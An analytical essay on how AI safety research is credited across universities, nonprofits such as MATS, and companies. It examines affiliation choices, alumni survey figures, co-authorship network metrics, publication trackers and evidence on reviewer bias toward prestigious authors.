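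*Do application features predict post-program publications?*, an unsigned 2026 analysis by MATS, takes its counts from a publication tracker rather than from fellows' own reports. It lists each fellow under the last cohort they joined. Across the fifth to eighth cohorts, 134 of the 179 people who ended with an extension had at least one publication (75%), compared with 69 of the 116 who ended with the main program (59%). The extra months probably help, but part of the gap may arise because mentors endorse the projects that are going well. In two later cohorts, an applicant's earlier publication record was the strongest single predictor of later publication, so some of these papers would probably have appeared without MATS.

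The fellow then has to decide which affiliation to list. MIT advises its researchers to list the place where they were working or studying when they did the research, even if they have since moved. That advice settles most cases, but a student on a fellowship could accurately list either of two places. In winter 2023–24, 48% of MATS fellows were pursuing a degree. If one of them worked with a mentor at Redwood and listed a university, their paper would be a joint paper, even if no professor at the university knew about the project.

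*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a judge who hasn't read a story can answer questions about it after two language models, which have the text, argue for opposite answers. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after questioning a single model that argued for one answer, and 60% with no help. The paper's contributors list their affiliations in different ways. Akbir Khan of University College London shares first authorship with John Hughes, who lists MATS and the company Speechmatics, and Dan Valentine, who lists only MATS. The last author, Ethan Perez, lists Anthropic and FAR.AI. In a testimonial that MATS publishes, Valentine credits his mentor, whom he calls Ethan, with research advice, a large computing budget and introductions to people who became collaborators.

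The debate paper counts as joint because it lists UCL alongside Redwood and FAR.AI, though each of those nonprofits appears only as the second affiliation of an Anthropic researcher. MATS doesn't count toward the definition because it mainly trains researchers and doesn't run its own research agenda. If the ten authors get equal credit, and each author's share is divided equally among their affiliations, UCL gets 40%, Anthropic 30%, MATS 15%, and Speechmatics, Redwood and FAR.AI 5% each. MATS would get nothing if Valentine and Hughes had thanked it in the acknowledgments instead of listing it as an affiliation. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) credits MATS in its acknowledgments, which state that the work was done during the program and thank two people for managing the project.

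Fellows can also go on to universities. Johannes Treutlein was a fellow in summer 2022 under Hubinger, who was then at MIRI, and the two wrote a paper on the risks of using AI systems to make predictions. Treutlein then began a doctorate at CHAI and has worked at Anthropic since 2024. About 22% of the fellows in the 2024 extension were doing doctorates five months later. A nonprofit's former trainee may therefore appear on a later paper as a university co-author, with nothing on the title page to show the earlier connection.

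### What MATS alumni report

In MATS's 2024 survey of its former fellows, which had a response rate of 46%, 68% of respondents said they had published alignment research during or since the program. The most common output was a post on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with alignment researchers, which 45% reported. Forum posts don't require reviewers or a university affiliation, so the 68% figure is not a rate of academic publication. The share among all the former fellows surveyed could be anywhere from 31%, if none of those who didn't reply had published, to 85%, if all of them had.

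A second survey, in the third quarter of 2025, drew 123 replies. MATS breaks down 106 of them by cohort, and those figures imply that 68 people (64%) had published since the program and 35 (33%) had a paper at a leading conference. In at least one cohort, the people who replied seem to have been unusually successful. All six respondents who had finished with the main program of winter 2023–24 reported a publication, but MATS's tracker lists publications for only 14 of the 26 people in that group. For the 2025 extension cohort, the publication rate was lower in the survey (33%) than in the tracker (63%), perhaps because papers came out after the survey closed.

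The same respondents most often said the program had given them better research or technical skills (32 mentions), followed by a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from the mentor (21). The written summary ranks connections and credentials above skills, contrary to these counts. The employment figures are even harder to use. In one cohort of 18 respondents, 94% supposedly work at an AI safety organization and 100% at a frontier laboratory. Someone on a laboratory's safety team could belong in both categories, but it is hard to believe that all 18 work at frontier laboratories.

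Alumni also give their views on what would have happened without MATS. Ryan Kidd, one of its two executive directors, quotes some of the 2024 answers in a reply to Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*. Among respondents, 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened otherwise. Another 10% of alumni said that MATS had brought publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months. Hoogland thought that Timaeus's research agenda would probably have emerged anyway, but more than a year later.

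Alumni can reliably report whether they published, who introduced them to their co-authors and what they had planned to do with the time. But they can't observe the career they would have had without the program, and people who enjoyed a generous fellowship may give it too much credit. The 78% is even weaker evidence because it combines "possibly" with "probably", and almost anything would possibly not have happened without the program.

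At the start of their program, before their results could influence their answers, the winter 2023–24 MATS fellows said what they would most likely be doing that winter if MATS did not exist. Alignment research without a mentor was the answer for 24%, alignment research with a mentor for 13%, other work at a technology company for 21%, and taking classes for 13%. More than a third therefore expected to do alignment research anyway. For most of that group, MATS added a mentor who was likely to become a co-author.

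Thomas-Walters, a professional program evaluator who is new to AI safety, examined 17 such programs and found that none had published a comparison with people who did not take part. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims. She considers MATS one of the most transparent of the 17, but notes that 30% of its alumni would have joined without any stipend. She argues that people this motivated are the most likely to have entered alignment research on their own, so MATS may be presenting the results of its selection as the effect of its training.

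She proposes comparing the applicants who only just got in with those who only just missed. Let $s$ be an applicant's score, $c$ the score needed for a place, and $Y$ an outcome such as whether the person later published. The effect of the program on people near the cutoff is then

$$\tau=\lim_{s\downarrow c}E[Y\mid s]-\lim_{s\uparrow c}E[Y\mid s]$$

Applicants just above and just below the cutoff $c$ should be about equally able, so a jump in publications at that point would be hard to explain by selection. The records already exist, and a researcher can use public sources to find out who went on to publish.

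MATS's procedure would complicate this. In summer 2026, a combined score decided which 600 or so applicants could apply to streams, but the streams then chose whom to admit and almost never ranked applicants from the bottom of that group. Hardly anyone just above the cutoff received a place, so there would be little effect to measure there. Comparing the 120 people with offers to the 63 on the waiting list would come closer, although mentors ranked people by different standards. Thomas-Walters acknowledges that most programs are too small to study separately and suggests pooling several.

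Kidd objects mainly to a different proposal, from another commenter, that MATS admit some applicants by lottery. He replies that mentors volunteer their time, insist on choosing their own fellows and are scarcer than good applicants. The most important outcomes also take 6 to 18 months to appear, which he considers a long wait if very powerful AI is only a few years away. Thomas-Walters answers that looking back at old applications would not require a mentor to accept anyone. Her position is stronger on this point, because her comparison would take some staff time but no places in the program. However, it would estimate the effect of MATS on publishing in general. To learn whether the program creates ties to universities, someone would also have to record the affiliations of all co-authors of both admitted and rejected applicants.

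### Support that leaves no author behind

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) lists eight authors and no institutions. The only sign of an affiliation on the first page is an MIT e-mail address for Jason Gross. In the acknowledgments, the researchers thank ARC for funding, a program of the Cambridge AI Safety Hub for setting up the collaboration, and FAR Labs, an office that FAR.AI runs in Berkeley, for hosting them. Lawrence Chan, whose affiliations were hard to determine, is the last author.

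Gross and colleagues set out to prove how accurate a small neural network is at picking the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The simplest proof is to run the network on all 16.8 million possible inputs. By working out how the network does the task, they found a proof that needs about four million times less computation and still guarantees an accuracy of at least 95.3%; the true accuracy is 99.9%. At least three alignment or safety groups made this work possible, but none of them would appear in a count based on affiliations.

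The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) mainly provides hiring and purchasing support to university research groups, and its partners have included CHAI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. If a professor needs a programmer for four months, a university may have to create a post, advertise it and wait for several offices to approve it. BERI can hire the programmer itself, and the university's hiring and purchasing rules don't apply because the university never holds the money.

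An assistant on BERI's payroll who works with a university group every day might reasonably list only that group as an affiliation. The paper would then look like university work, although BERI, a nonprofit, had paid for some of the labor.

The Center for AI Safety lets researchers use its computing cluster free of charge for work on AI safety. Experiments on large language models require specialized chips that few university laboratories can afford in quantity. Users have no reason to list the Center as an affiliation or to add its staff as authors, but the Center can still affect what universities study because it decides which projects qualify. A doctoral student choosing between two topics might well pick the one that comes with free computing. It is difficult to tell how often this happens, since students who would have chosen the safety topic anyway apply for the same access.

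### What the ties cost

Mentoring takes time from research, and 95% of the mentors in MATS's winter 2023–24 program said that taking on another fellow would have hurt their own projects. Fellows risk being without paid work afterward. When MATS followed up with 18 of the 36 people from the 2024 extension about five months later, three had no paid position. Several fellows had worried about the instability of independent research. A university post or doctoral place would have eased that worry.

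Universities offer that stability, but their rules can be hard for small research groups to work under. The best-known case is the Future of Humanity Institute, where both Armstrong and Evans had worked. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it at Oxford in 2005, and it belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy. The faculty stopped it from hiring and raising funds in 2020, and in late 2023 decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The institute closed on April 16, 2024.

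Anders Sandberg, who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute for most of its existence, blamed the faculty's bureaucracy for slowly suffocating it. By his account, the staff had to read and write 308 e-mails before they could spend one small grant already approved by both the funder and the university. Such delays help explain why university groups turn to BERI, and why a researcher might prefer to start a nonprofit and keep the university as a second affiliation.

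In a brief public reply, Oxford said that it regularly reviews how it organizes research and had decided after such a review to close the institute. It acknowledged the institute's contribution to a new field and said it expected researchers elsewhere in the university to continue the work. It did not answer the complaints about administration in detail, so the fullest account of the dispute comes from the institute's side. Sandberg conceded that the institute had put too little effort into its relations with the faculty. A faculty is responsible for the people it employs and the money it accepts, whoever raised it, and some of what the institute's staff experienced as obstruction may have been ordinary caution about a group that had grown quickly on outside funding.

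## Who is credited in co-authorship networks and publication counts

Across hundreds of papers, the affiliations that authors choose to list help determine which institutions look important. Some analysts have mapped who writes with whom to find the best-connected people and institutions, while others have counted each institution's papers. Both methods depend on rules the analyst chooses, and changing a rule can change which kind of institution ranks highest.

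### A network of 200 papers

In *What holds AI safety together?* (2026), Anna Thieser and a colleague at Columbia University mapped co-authorship across 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025. They picked the papers by hand, aiming for works that people in the field treat as canonical. They started from landmark papers and found more through X, LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and Google Scholar. They checked the result against four reading lists: LessWrong's selection of its best AI safety posts, CHAI's recommended materials, the syllabus for Boaz Barak's Harvard course, and the references in a textbook by Dan Hendrycks. The 200 papers have 1,815 authors from 363 institutions.

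In the network of people, a tie joins every two authors who share a paper. A paper with $n$ authors gives each pair a tie of weight

$$w=\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-1}}$$

so two authors of a 5-author paper get a tie of 0.5, and two authors of a 17-author paper get a tie of 0.25. The purpose is to stop papers with long author lists from dominating the network, but the formula only partly achieves this. Each author of the 5-author paper has four ties of 0.5, which add up to 2. Each author of the 17-author paper has sixteen ties of 0.25, which add up to 4. Dividing by $n-1$, without the square root, would give every author a total of exactly 1 from every paper. The difference matters here because the 200 papers average at least nine authors each.

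Thieser and her colleague rank people by betweenness centrality, which measures how often a person lies on the shortest route between two others. If $\sigma_{st}$ is the number of shortest routes between authors $s$ and $t$, and $\sigma_{st}(v)$ is the number of those that pass through author $v$, then the betweenness of $v$ is

$$b(v)=\sum_{s<t}\frac{\sigma_{st}(v)}{\sigma_{st}}$$

Redwood's paper on GPT-2 small has five authors, who all have ties to one another. If Jacob Steinhardt, the Berkeley professor among them, also wrote a paper with three students who had never worked with the other four, he would be the only link between the two groups. There are 12 ways to pair one of the four with one of the students, so his betweenness would be 12 and everyone else's would be 0. He would get the same score whether he had directed both projects or only commented on the drafts.

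Over 95% of the authors belong to one connected network. Fewer than 10% have more than one affiliation across the 200 papers, but they make up over 60% of the authors above the 75th percentile of betweenness. Most people with multiple affiliations changed sectors in mid-career, while a minority were graduate students who left academia after their first publications. Academics are also overrepresented among authors with the highest betweenness. Thieser and her colleague conclude that a small group of people with several affiliations holds the network together. They call AI safety a "trading zone", in which universities, companies and nonprofits exchange knowledge, money, computing power and legitimacy but remain independent.

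Those two percentages can't both describe a full quarter of the authors. A quarter of 1,815 is about 454 people, and 60% of that is 272, but fewer than 182 authors have several affiliations. The group above the 75th percentile can therefore contain at most about 300 people. The most likely explanation is that so many authors have a betweenness of zero that the 75th percentile is itself zero. Anyone with only one paper in the collection scores zero, because that person's co-authors are all directly connected to one another.

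A high score therefore requires at least two papers. A recorded change of employer does too, because it only appears when someone lists different institutions on different papers. Some of the overlap between having several affiliations and being central would therefore exist even if changing jobs did nothing for a person's connections.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, built a co-authorship network from 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics at 12 conferences. They excluded the 78% of the 20,690 authors who had only one paper. The best-connected 1% of the rest, about 46 people, lay on 58.0% of the shortest routes between safety researchers and ethics researchers. The figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random among the same authors, and 38.3% when they instead rewired the ties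 at random while keeping each author's number of ties. Much of the apparent dependence on a few brokers therefore arises because a few people have many more co-authors than everyone else.

Roytburg and Miller have firmer evidence that the two communities are separate. They classify 83.1% of the ties as within one community, and 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs can reach each other in five steps, compared with 21.5% under random labels. Thieser and her colleague could run a similar test on the Columbia data by shuffling the label "several affiliations" among authors with the same number of papers, then checking whether authors who really have several affiliations still come out ahead.

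### Why universities outrank the companies

The second Columbia network joins institutions. If a paper has $a$ authors from one institution and $b$ from another, it adds a tie of weight

$$w=\ln(1+ab)$$

between them. A paper with five authors from each gives a tie of $\ln 26$, or 3.26, and a paper with nine from one and one from the other gives $\ln 10$, or 2.30. The idea is that a collaboration is stronger when more people on each side are in contact.

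The Go paper fits the first case. Five of its authors list FAR.AI and five list Berkeley, if Adam Gleave counts once for each, so the tie between those two institutions is 3.26. MIT has only one author, Tony Wang, who invented the search method. The calculation doesn't count that contribution, so MIT's ties with FAR.AI and Berkeley are each $\ln 6$, or 1.79.

The formula for institutions does not give ties less weight on papers with many participants. On a paper with one author from each of 20 institutions, every institution gets 19 ties of $\ln 2$, or 0.69, for a total of 13.2, four times what Berkeley gets from its tie with FAR.AI on the Go paper. A professor who signs a large survey such as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* may therefore raise a university's position more than one who works closely with a single nonprofit.

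For institutions, Thieser and her colleague use eigenvector centrality. An institution scores highly if it has strong ties to other institutions that score highly:

$$x_i=\frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_j w_{ij}x_j$$

Here $x_i$ is the score of institution $i$, $w_{ij}$ is its tie with institution $j$, and $\lambda$ is a constant that makes the scores consistent with one another. A computer starts with equal scores and applies the formula repeatedly until the scores settle.

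Elite universities rank highest. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind each have more papers in the collection than any university or nonprofit, but they rank much lower. Thieser and her colleague take this to mean that the companies work more in isolation than universities and nonprofits. A paper by ten Anthropic employees raises Anthropic's paper count but creates no tie with another organization. The low rank is therefore good evidence that the companies often publish alone, but weak evidence about whether readers give them less credit for what they publish.

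They also report an assortativity of 0.087. This measure would be 1 if institutions co-authored papers only with others of their own type, and 0 if type made no difference. The low value supports their view that collaboration across types is common. It doesn't show who led those collaborations, and because the network combines eleven years of papers, it doesn't show whether universities became more central over time.

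The choice of papers also matters. One commenter observed that the collection reflects what the compilers of the four reading lists consider canonical. Two of those lists come from universities, and academics may be more likely to know and recommend other academics' work. A canon also consists of papers that have already won recognition, so it is likely to miss organizations whose work went unrecognized. Thieser and her colleague replied that any hand-picked sample reflects the opinions of whoever picks it, and asked for suggestions to balance theirs. They agreed that a larger, less selective collection would be an important check. They had avoided choosing papers by keyword because they feared this would misrepresent a field with such varied participants.

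### The affiliations of fellows and mentors

In another comment, Kidd, the MATS director who had debated Thomas-Walters, argued that 200 papers were too few. MATS alone had contributed to about 185, and he estimated that adding similar programs' papers would bring the total to 400 or 500. He also suggested that universities might seem central partly because nonprofit fellowship programs use mentors from other institutions. Kidd has an interest in the outcome because he runs one of the programs that the collection may underrepresent, but a larger collection would test his suggestion.

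Borrowed mentors alone would not favor universities, because many mentors, such as Ethan Perez of Anthropic, work elsewhere. Thieser and her colleague reply that fellows may also list their graduate programs, which would favor universities. Many fellows are also students, so this could affect many papers.

Suppose four fellows from four universities spend three months at the MATS office and write a paper with a mentor from Redwood. If each fellow lists their university, the network gains ten ties of 0.69. Four connect Redwood to a university, and the other six connect universities that had no contact with one another. MATS does not appear. If the fellows all list MATS instead, the same paper produces a single tie of 1.61, between MATS and Redwood, and no university appears.

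Thieser and her colleague said they would check how often this happens and look for a way to mark mentors and fellows in the network. Thieser had presented related research with the sociologist Gil Eyal in March 2025. According to Stanford PACS's *Technology, Culture, and Power Speaker Series* (2025), that talk drew on 168 job postings. A paper with nearly the same title, *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, was on the program of a sociology conference in August 2026. Its abstract includes the network study and repeats the claim that researchers with "hybrid credentials" connect universities to companies, but it contains no revised figures or mention of fellowship programs.

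### Counting by lead organization

A public tracker that appeared in 2026 starts from all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had accepted for their main tracks since 2019. It first used a language model to sort them by title and abstract into four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. The model classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety.

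The second stage used the full text of the safety papers. A program searched the front matter and acknowledgments for names from a list of safety organizations, fellowship programs and funders. A language model then checked whether each match was an affiliation, an acknowledgment or a passing mention. It also picked each paper's primary organization, the one presumed to have led the work. About 600 papers had a confirmed link to an organization or funder on the list.

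MATS is the primary organization on 48 papers, Mila on 46 and Google DeepMind on 42. If the tracker counts every paper that lists an organization as an affiliation, companies rank highest, with 107 papers for Google DeepMind, 74 for OpenAI and 51 for Anthropic. The first count excludes 65 papers that list Google DeepMind because the tracker does not record DeepMind as having led them. A paper with one DeepMind researcher and several university authors counts toward the 107 but not the 42.

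The rule for choosing a primary organization is stricter for companies than for others. A company must supply the authors who lead the paper, whereas a fellowship program counts as the host even if only the acknowledgments mention it. The tracker's developers deliberately let the model apply a looser rule to other non-companies, and they note that this inflated Mila's total. The model credited Mila with some papers because its members had co-authored or mentored them, but gave Anthropic and DeepMind no credit for doing the same. The developers also estimate that the search missed about 10% of affiliations with organizations on the list. The order of MATS, Mila and Google DeepMind is not reliable, because only six papers separate first place from third.

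This rule can shift credit away from universities. The tracker would credit MATS with a paper like *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding*, which mentions MATS only in its acknowledgments, whatever universities its authors listed. The rule can also shift credit away from independent alignment organizations. If a MATS fellow writes a paper with a mentor at Redwood, the tracker may well treat MATS as the host, even though Redwood supplied the research agenda and supervision.

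The tracker can't be used to compare nonprofits with universities in general, because its list evidently leaves out ordinary universities. If an affiliation with Berkeley or MIT counted, far more than a quarter of the safety papers would match. The list does include Mila, which shares researchers with universities in Montreal. The rankings mostly compare safety organizations and companies with one another.

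Funders rarely appear in rankings of institutions, but the tracker counts them too. Open Philanthropy, which has supported both CHAI and MIRI, appears in the acknowledgments of 120 papers, about 5% of all the safety papers and a fifth of those with a confirmed link. The next most frequent philanthropic funders, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Future of Life Institute, appear in 10 and 8. A Berkeley paper funded by Open Philanthropy counts as university work in a ranking by affiliation and as work with a tracked funder here.

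Conference papers are only part of what nonprofits publish. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) accounted for this in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, which compares 1,780 papers on AI safety with 1,775 on AI ethics. They took the ethics papers from the proceedings of two conferences. Safety research has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, and much of it appears first as preprints and blog posts, so for safety they started with an existing collection of peer-reviewed papers and added work from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

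A count limited to peer-reviewed papers probably favors universities, however it credits affiliations, because academics generally need such papers for their careers and nonprofit researchers often don't. It can also miss joint work such as *Representation Engineering*, which is a preprint.

### Rankings and registries without a place for nonprofits

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, counts far more papers. It uses a machine learning model to identify articles on AI safety and credits each article to every organization with at least one author on it. For 2019 to 2024, Carnegie Mellon has the most articles with 646, followed by Tsinghua University with 588, the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 494, MIT with 452, Stanford with 445 and Berkeley with 412.

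No alignment nonprofit is in the top ten, but this doesn't indicate that universities have taken credit from them. Microsoft, in tenth place, has 326 articles. MATS has about 185 papers by Kidd's count, so it would fall well short even if ETO recorded all of them, and Redwood and FAR.AI are much smaller. OpenAI and Anthropic aren't in the top ten companies either, where Baidu is tenth with 76 articles. ETO defines AI safety very broadly, which favors large institutions that work on many related topics.

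The order is also unstable. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* describes the previous edition, which covered 2018 to 2023 and ranked Google first, followed by Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. Google is apparently seventh in the later edition, with 363 articles. The share of articles with an American author fell from 30% to 21% between the two editions. Five of the six years overlap, so changes in the data or the model probably explain more of these differences than changes in who did the research. ETO describes its numbers as estimates. Restricting the later ranking to the most-cited articles also changes the order, putting Tsinghua ahead of Carnegie Mellon.

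Studies of this size need software to classify affiliations by type of institution, and nonprofits fit the usual categories badly. In *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, Yamauchi and Katsurai (2024) classified every affiliation in 20,549 papers from two conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, as academia or industry. They first matched names to the Research Organization Registry (ROR), a public list that assigns each institution to one of eight types. They counted only the type "Company" as industry, so a nonprofit in the registry counted as academia, along with universities, hospitals and government bodies.

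For names without a good match, Yamauchi and Katsurai combined three methods. The first checked an existing list and classed any other name as industry unless it contained a word such as "School" or part of the word "University". The second searched Google for the name and looked for web addresses ending in .edu, .ac or .gov. The third was a classifier trained on names already in the registry. When the methods disagreed, people decided, but they could choose only academia or industry. If FAR.AI is in the registry as a nonprofit, this scheme counts a paper by FAR.AI and Berkeley as purely academic. If it isn't, the first two methods would probably class FAR.AI as industry, and the same paper could count as a collaboration between industry and academia.

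Something similar can happen in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (Maganur and Kejriwal, 2026), which covers about 127,000 AI preprints from 2021 to 2025. The study took affiliations mainly from OpenAlex, an open database of publications, and used a language model to label each paper academic, industry, mixed or unknown. If the affiliations were unclear, the model used the authors' e-mail addresses. It classified addresses ending in .ai as industry, which would include FAR.AI's, and some ending in .org as unknown, which could include METR's.

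Of the preprints from 2025, 37% remained unknown. Maganur and Kejriwal checked 50 of these by hand and found that 62% were academic, 30% mixed and the rest industry. They then assigned the other unknown papers from that year to the three categories at random in those proportions. A METR paper assigned this way would have had a 62% chance of being counted as academic. This hardly matters for general trends in AI, since nonprofits write a tiny share of the papers, but the random assignment alone could produce the result of a study about nonprofits.

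These studies still offer a baseline, since joint papers can be compared with collaborations between companies and universities. Yamauchi and Katsurai found 1,919 papers that combined industry and academia. In recent years, about 80% of them had a first author from academia, perhaps because many were by students on company internships. Of the five joint papers in the earlier table, three have a first author who lists only a nonprofit, and one has a first author at MIT. The fifth, *Representation Engineering*, has a first author, Andy Zou, who lists both the Center for AI Safety and Carnegie Mellon. This suggests that alignment nonprofits more often supply the main contributor, though five well-known papers are not a representative sample. Counting by first author would then favor nonprofits, while counting by last author would give more credit to universities.

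Joint papers may also become more common simply because teams grow. Suppose that 80% of authors are academics, 20% work in industry, and teams form at random. A two-person team then includes both groups 32% of the time. A five-person team does so with probability

$$1-0.8^5-0.2^5\approx 0.67$$

Maganur and Kejriwal divide the observed share of mixed papers by the share that random teams of the same sizes would produce. The result is well below 1 in all the major subfields, which is unsurprising because people mostly write with colleagues at their own institution. The same ratio for nonprofits and universities would show whether joint papers have become more common than team size alone would predict, but someone would first have to classify nonprofits separately.

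### Whether credit moved

The counts disagree about who leads, and sometimes a single dataset gives two answers:

| Papers | Rule | Who leads |
|---|---|---|
| 200 canonical papers, Thieser and her colleague | Number of papers | Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind |
| The same 200 papers | Eigenvector centrality | Elite universities |
| 2,328 conference papers, 2026 tracker | Primary organization | MATS (48), Mila (46), Google DeepMind (42) |
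| The same 2,328 papers | Any affiliation | Google DeepMind (107), OpenAI (74), Anthropic (51) |
| Articles on AI safety in a broad sense, ETO | Any affiliation | Carnegie Mellon (646), Tsinghua (588), Chinese Academy of Sciences (494) |

Universities lead when a ranking counts connections to other institutions or uses a definition of safety broad enough to include much of ordinary computer science. None of these rankings shows that universities gained credit at the expense of nonprofits. Showing that would require applying the same ranking method at two points in time, or comparing where people worked with the affiliations they listed.

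The tracker has the only relevant figures over time. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a link to an organization or funder on the tracker's list. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with available text did, or 16%. The 2026 figures cover only ICLR and ICML, as NeurIPS had not yet taken place. Nine papers are too few for a reliable starting point, but the share was also higher across all the years before 2026 combined. Subtracting the 2026 figures from the overall totals leaves roughly 450 linked papers out of 1,350, or about a third.

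Although the number of linked papers rose from 5 to 150, their share of the total fell because researchers with no link to the listed organizations entered the field even faster, not because credit was transferred. Some of the linked papers are also university work with a philanthropic grant, so the decline doesn't measure the share of independent organizations alone.

*Goal Misgeneralization* is better evidence that credit can shift, because any count by affiliation would credit Cambridge and the other listed universities with research that began outside them. In the example of the four fellows at the MATS office, universities get 80% of the credit for the paper if the fellows list their graduate programs and none if they list MATS.

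A researcher could estimate how common this is by asking each author in a random sample of joint papers where they worked on the project and who paid them. The amount of credit that moved would be each university's share by listed affiliation minus its share by place of work. This difference would be zero if every author worked in one place and followed MIT's advice to list it.

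## Whether a university co-author helps a paper get accepted

The 2026 tracker counts only papers that conferences accepted, so it can't show whether a university co-author made acceptance more likely. Reviewers might judge a paper more generously if they recognize a professor's name or university. A co-author could also improve the paper, for example by catching an error, suggesting a missing experiment or explaining the result in terms that reviewers understand.

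Experimenters can measure how much reviewers' recognition of a co-author's name helps a paper by sending the same paper to different reviewers under different names. This method doesn't measure how much a co-author helps by improving the paper, because every reviewer reads the same version.

### When reviewers see the names

Reviewers see the authors' names in single-blind review but not in double-blind review. In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) compared the two at a conference on web search and data mining. They split the reviewers at random into two groups and showed names and affiliations to only one group. Each of the 500 papers went to two reviewers from each group. They used the double-blind reviewers' scores to measure a paper's quality, then checked whether its authors' identities also helped predict the other reviewers' recommendations.

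Among papers of the same measured quality, the odds that a reviewer who saw the authors' names would recommend acceptance were 1.58 times as high for a paper from one of 50 top universities as for a paper from elsewhere. The odds were 1.63 times as high for a paper with a famous author and 2.10 times as high for one from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so multiplying them by 1.58 turns a 25% chance into about 34%.

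Tomkins and colleagues also recorded whether most of a paper's authors worked at a university, counting nonprofits, companies and government bodies as non-academic. Reviewers showed no clear preference for universities as such. The odds ratio was 1.07, though the 95% confidence interval, from about 0.68 to 1.67, is too wide to rule out a moderate advantage. A Berkeley professor might therefore help a nonprofit's paper in a way that a student at a little-known university would not.

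The experiment ended before the reviewers discussed the papers, so it measured their recommendations, not the conference's decisions. Reviewers could also bid for the papers they wanted to review, and those who saw authors' names bid somewhat more often on papers from top universities. Some of these reviewers may have been assigned papers by people whose work they already liked.

A more serious criticism, made in *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (2019), is that this kind of test can find a nonexistent bias at least half the time, even when it is designed to keep the false alarm rate below 5%. One possible cause is that blind scores measure quality poorly. In the 2017 experiment, two blind reviewers' scores for the same paper had a correlation of only 0.38. If papers from top universities are better on average, affiliation can predict recommendations even when reviewers aren't biased,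 because it reflects quality that the blind scores missed.

Older experiments give mixed results. The economist Rebecca Blank randomly assigned 1,498 submissions to the *American Economic Review* to single-blind or double-blind review. According to Tomkins and colleagues' summary, authors at the top and bottom institutions did about equally well either way, while authors outside academia did better when reviewers could see who they were. Many of the authors outside academia probably worked for governments or central banks, whose names may impress reviewers more than a small nonprofit's.

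Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci tested the effect of affiliation by resubmitting twelve published psychology papers to the journals that had printed them, under invented names and obscure invented institutions. The journals recognized three as resubmissions and rejected eight of the other nine, often citing serious flaws in method. But Peters and Ceci did not resubmit any papers under the original names, so it is unclear how many of the eight would have been rejected anyway.

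Two broader studies suggest that reviewers respond to reputation. *The present and future of peer review* cites research on abstracts for a medical conference, in which single-blind review, where reviewers can see authors' names, favored authors at prestigious institutions in English-speaking countries. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* compares 71 computer science conferences and finds that newcomers to a conference wrote a smaller share of its papers when review was single-blind. Nonprofit researchers are often newcomers, and an experienced professor as co-author could make up for that under single-blind review. But the conferences that chose single-blind review may also differ from the others in other ways.

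*Nobel and novice* (2022), by Huber, Inoua and colleagues, measured how an author's fame affects peer review. A journal editor invited about 3,300 researchers to review a finance paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher. Each reviewer's copy named only Smith, only Inoua or neither. Smith and Inoua had not posted or presented the paper anywhere, so reviewers couldn't look it up.

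Among reviewers whose invitation named no author, 23% recommended rejection when the manuscript listed Smith as the author, 48% when it listed no author, and 65% when it listed Inoua. Each group had at least 100 reviewers, so these differences are very unlikely to be due to chance.

Smith and Inoua both worked at Chapman University, so the experiment tested the effect of fame, not affiliation. It also never showed both names together, as a joint paper would. Adding a famous professor to a list of unknown nonprofit researchers may therefore help less than the 42-percentage-point gap suggests. Few professors are as well known as a Nobel laureate, and the result comes from one paper at one journal.

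An author's name can also affect whether reviewers agree to review a paper. When the invitation named Smith, 39% of those who replied agreed, compared with 29% when it named Inoua. Reviewers who agreed after seeing Inoua's name judged the paper less harshly than those whose invitation was anonymous. Huber and colleagues found that this offset much of his disadvantage, and the remaining difference from fully anonymous review was not statistically significant.

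### What anonymity removes and a preprint restores

NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR now use double-blind review. For instance, the ICLR reviewers of the Redwood paper on GPT-2 small did not see Steinhardt's name or Berkeley's on the submission. Those names could have helped only if the reviewers had learned who wrote the paper in some other way.

*Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (Sun, Danfa and Teplitskiy, 2021) compares ICLR reviews from before and after the conference switched to double-blind review in 2018. The study sorted papers into thirds by how often other researchers had cited the authors' earlier work. Scores for the most-cited third fell after the switch, while the other two groups showed no clear change. Reviewers of the same paper also disagreed more, perhaps because they no longer had the authors' reputations as a shared guide.

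Acceptance decisions did not change significantly. Sun and colleagues think this is because many of the affected papers scored well above the cutoff even without the bonus. ICLR then accepted about half of its submissions by their definition, and the same bonus might affect more decisions at a conference that accepts a quarter. The evidence for the drop in scores is somewhat fragile, since a simpler analysis that treated prestige as a continuous scale found no effect.

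Area chairs may favor some institutions even if reviewers don't. *An Open Review of OpenReview* (Tran, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2020) compared papers with the same average reviewer score at ICLR from 2017 to 2020. Papers from the ten top-ranked universities were more likely to be accepted, an advantage equivalent to 0.15 points on the average score. Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Cornell accounted for most of this advantage.

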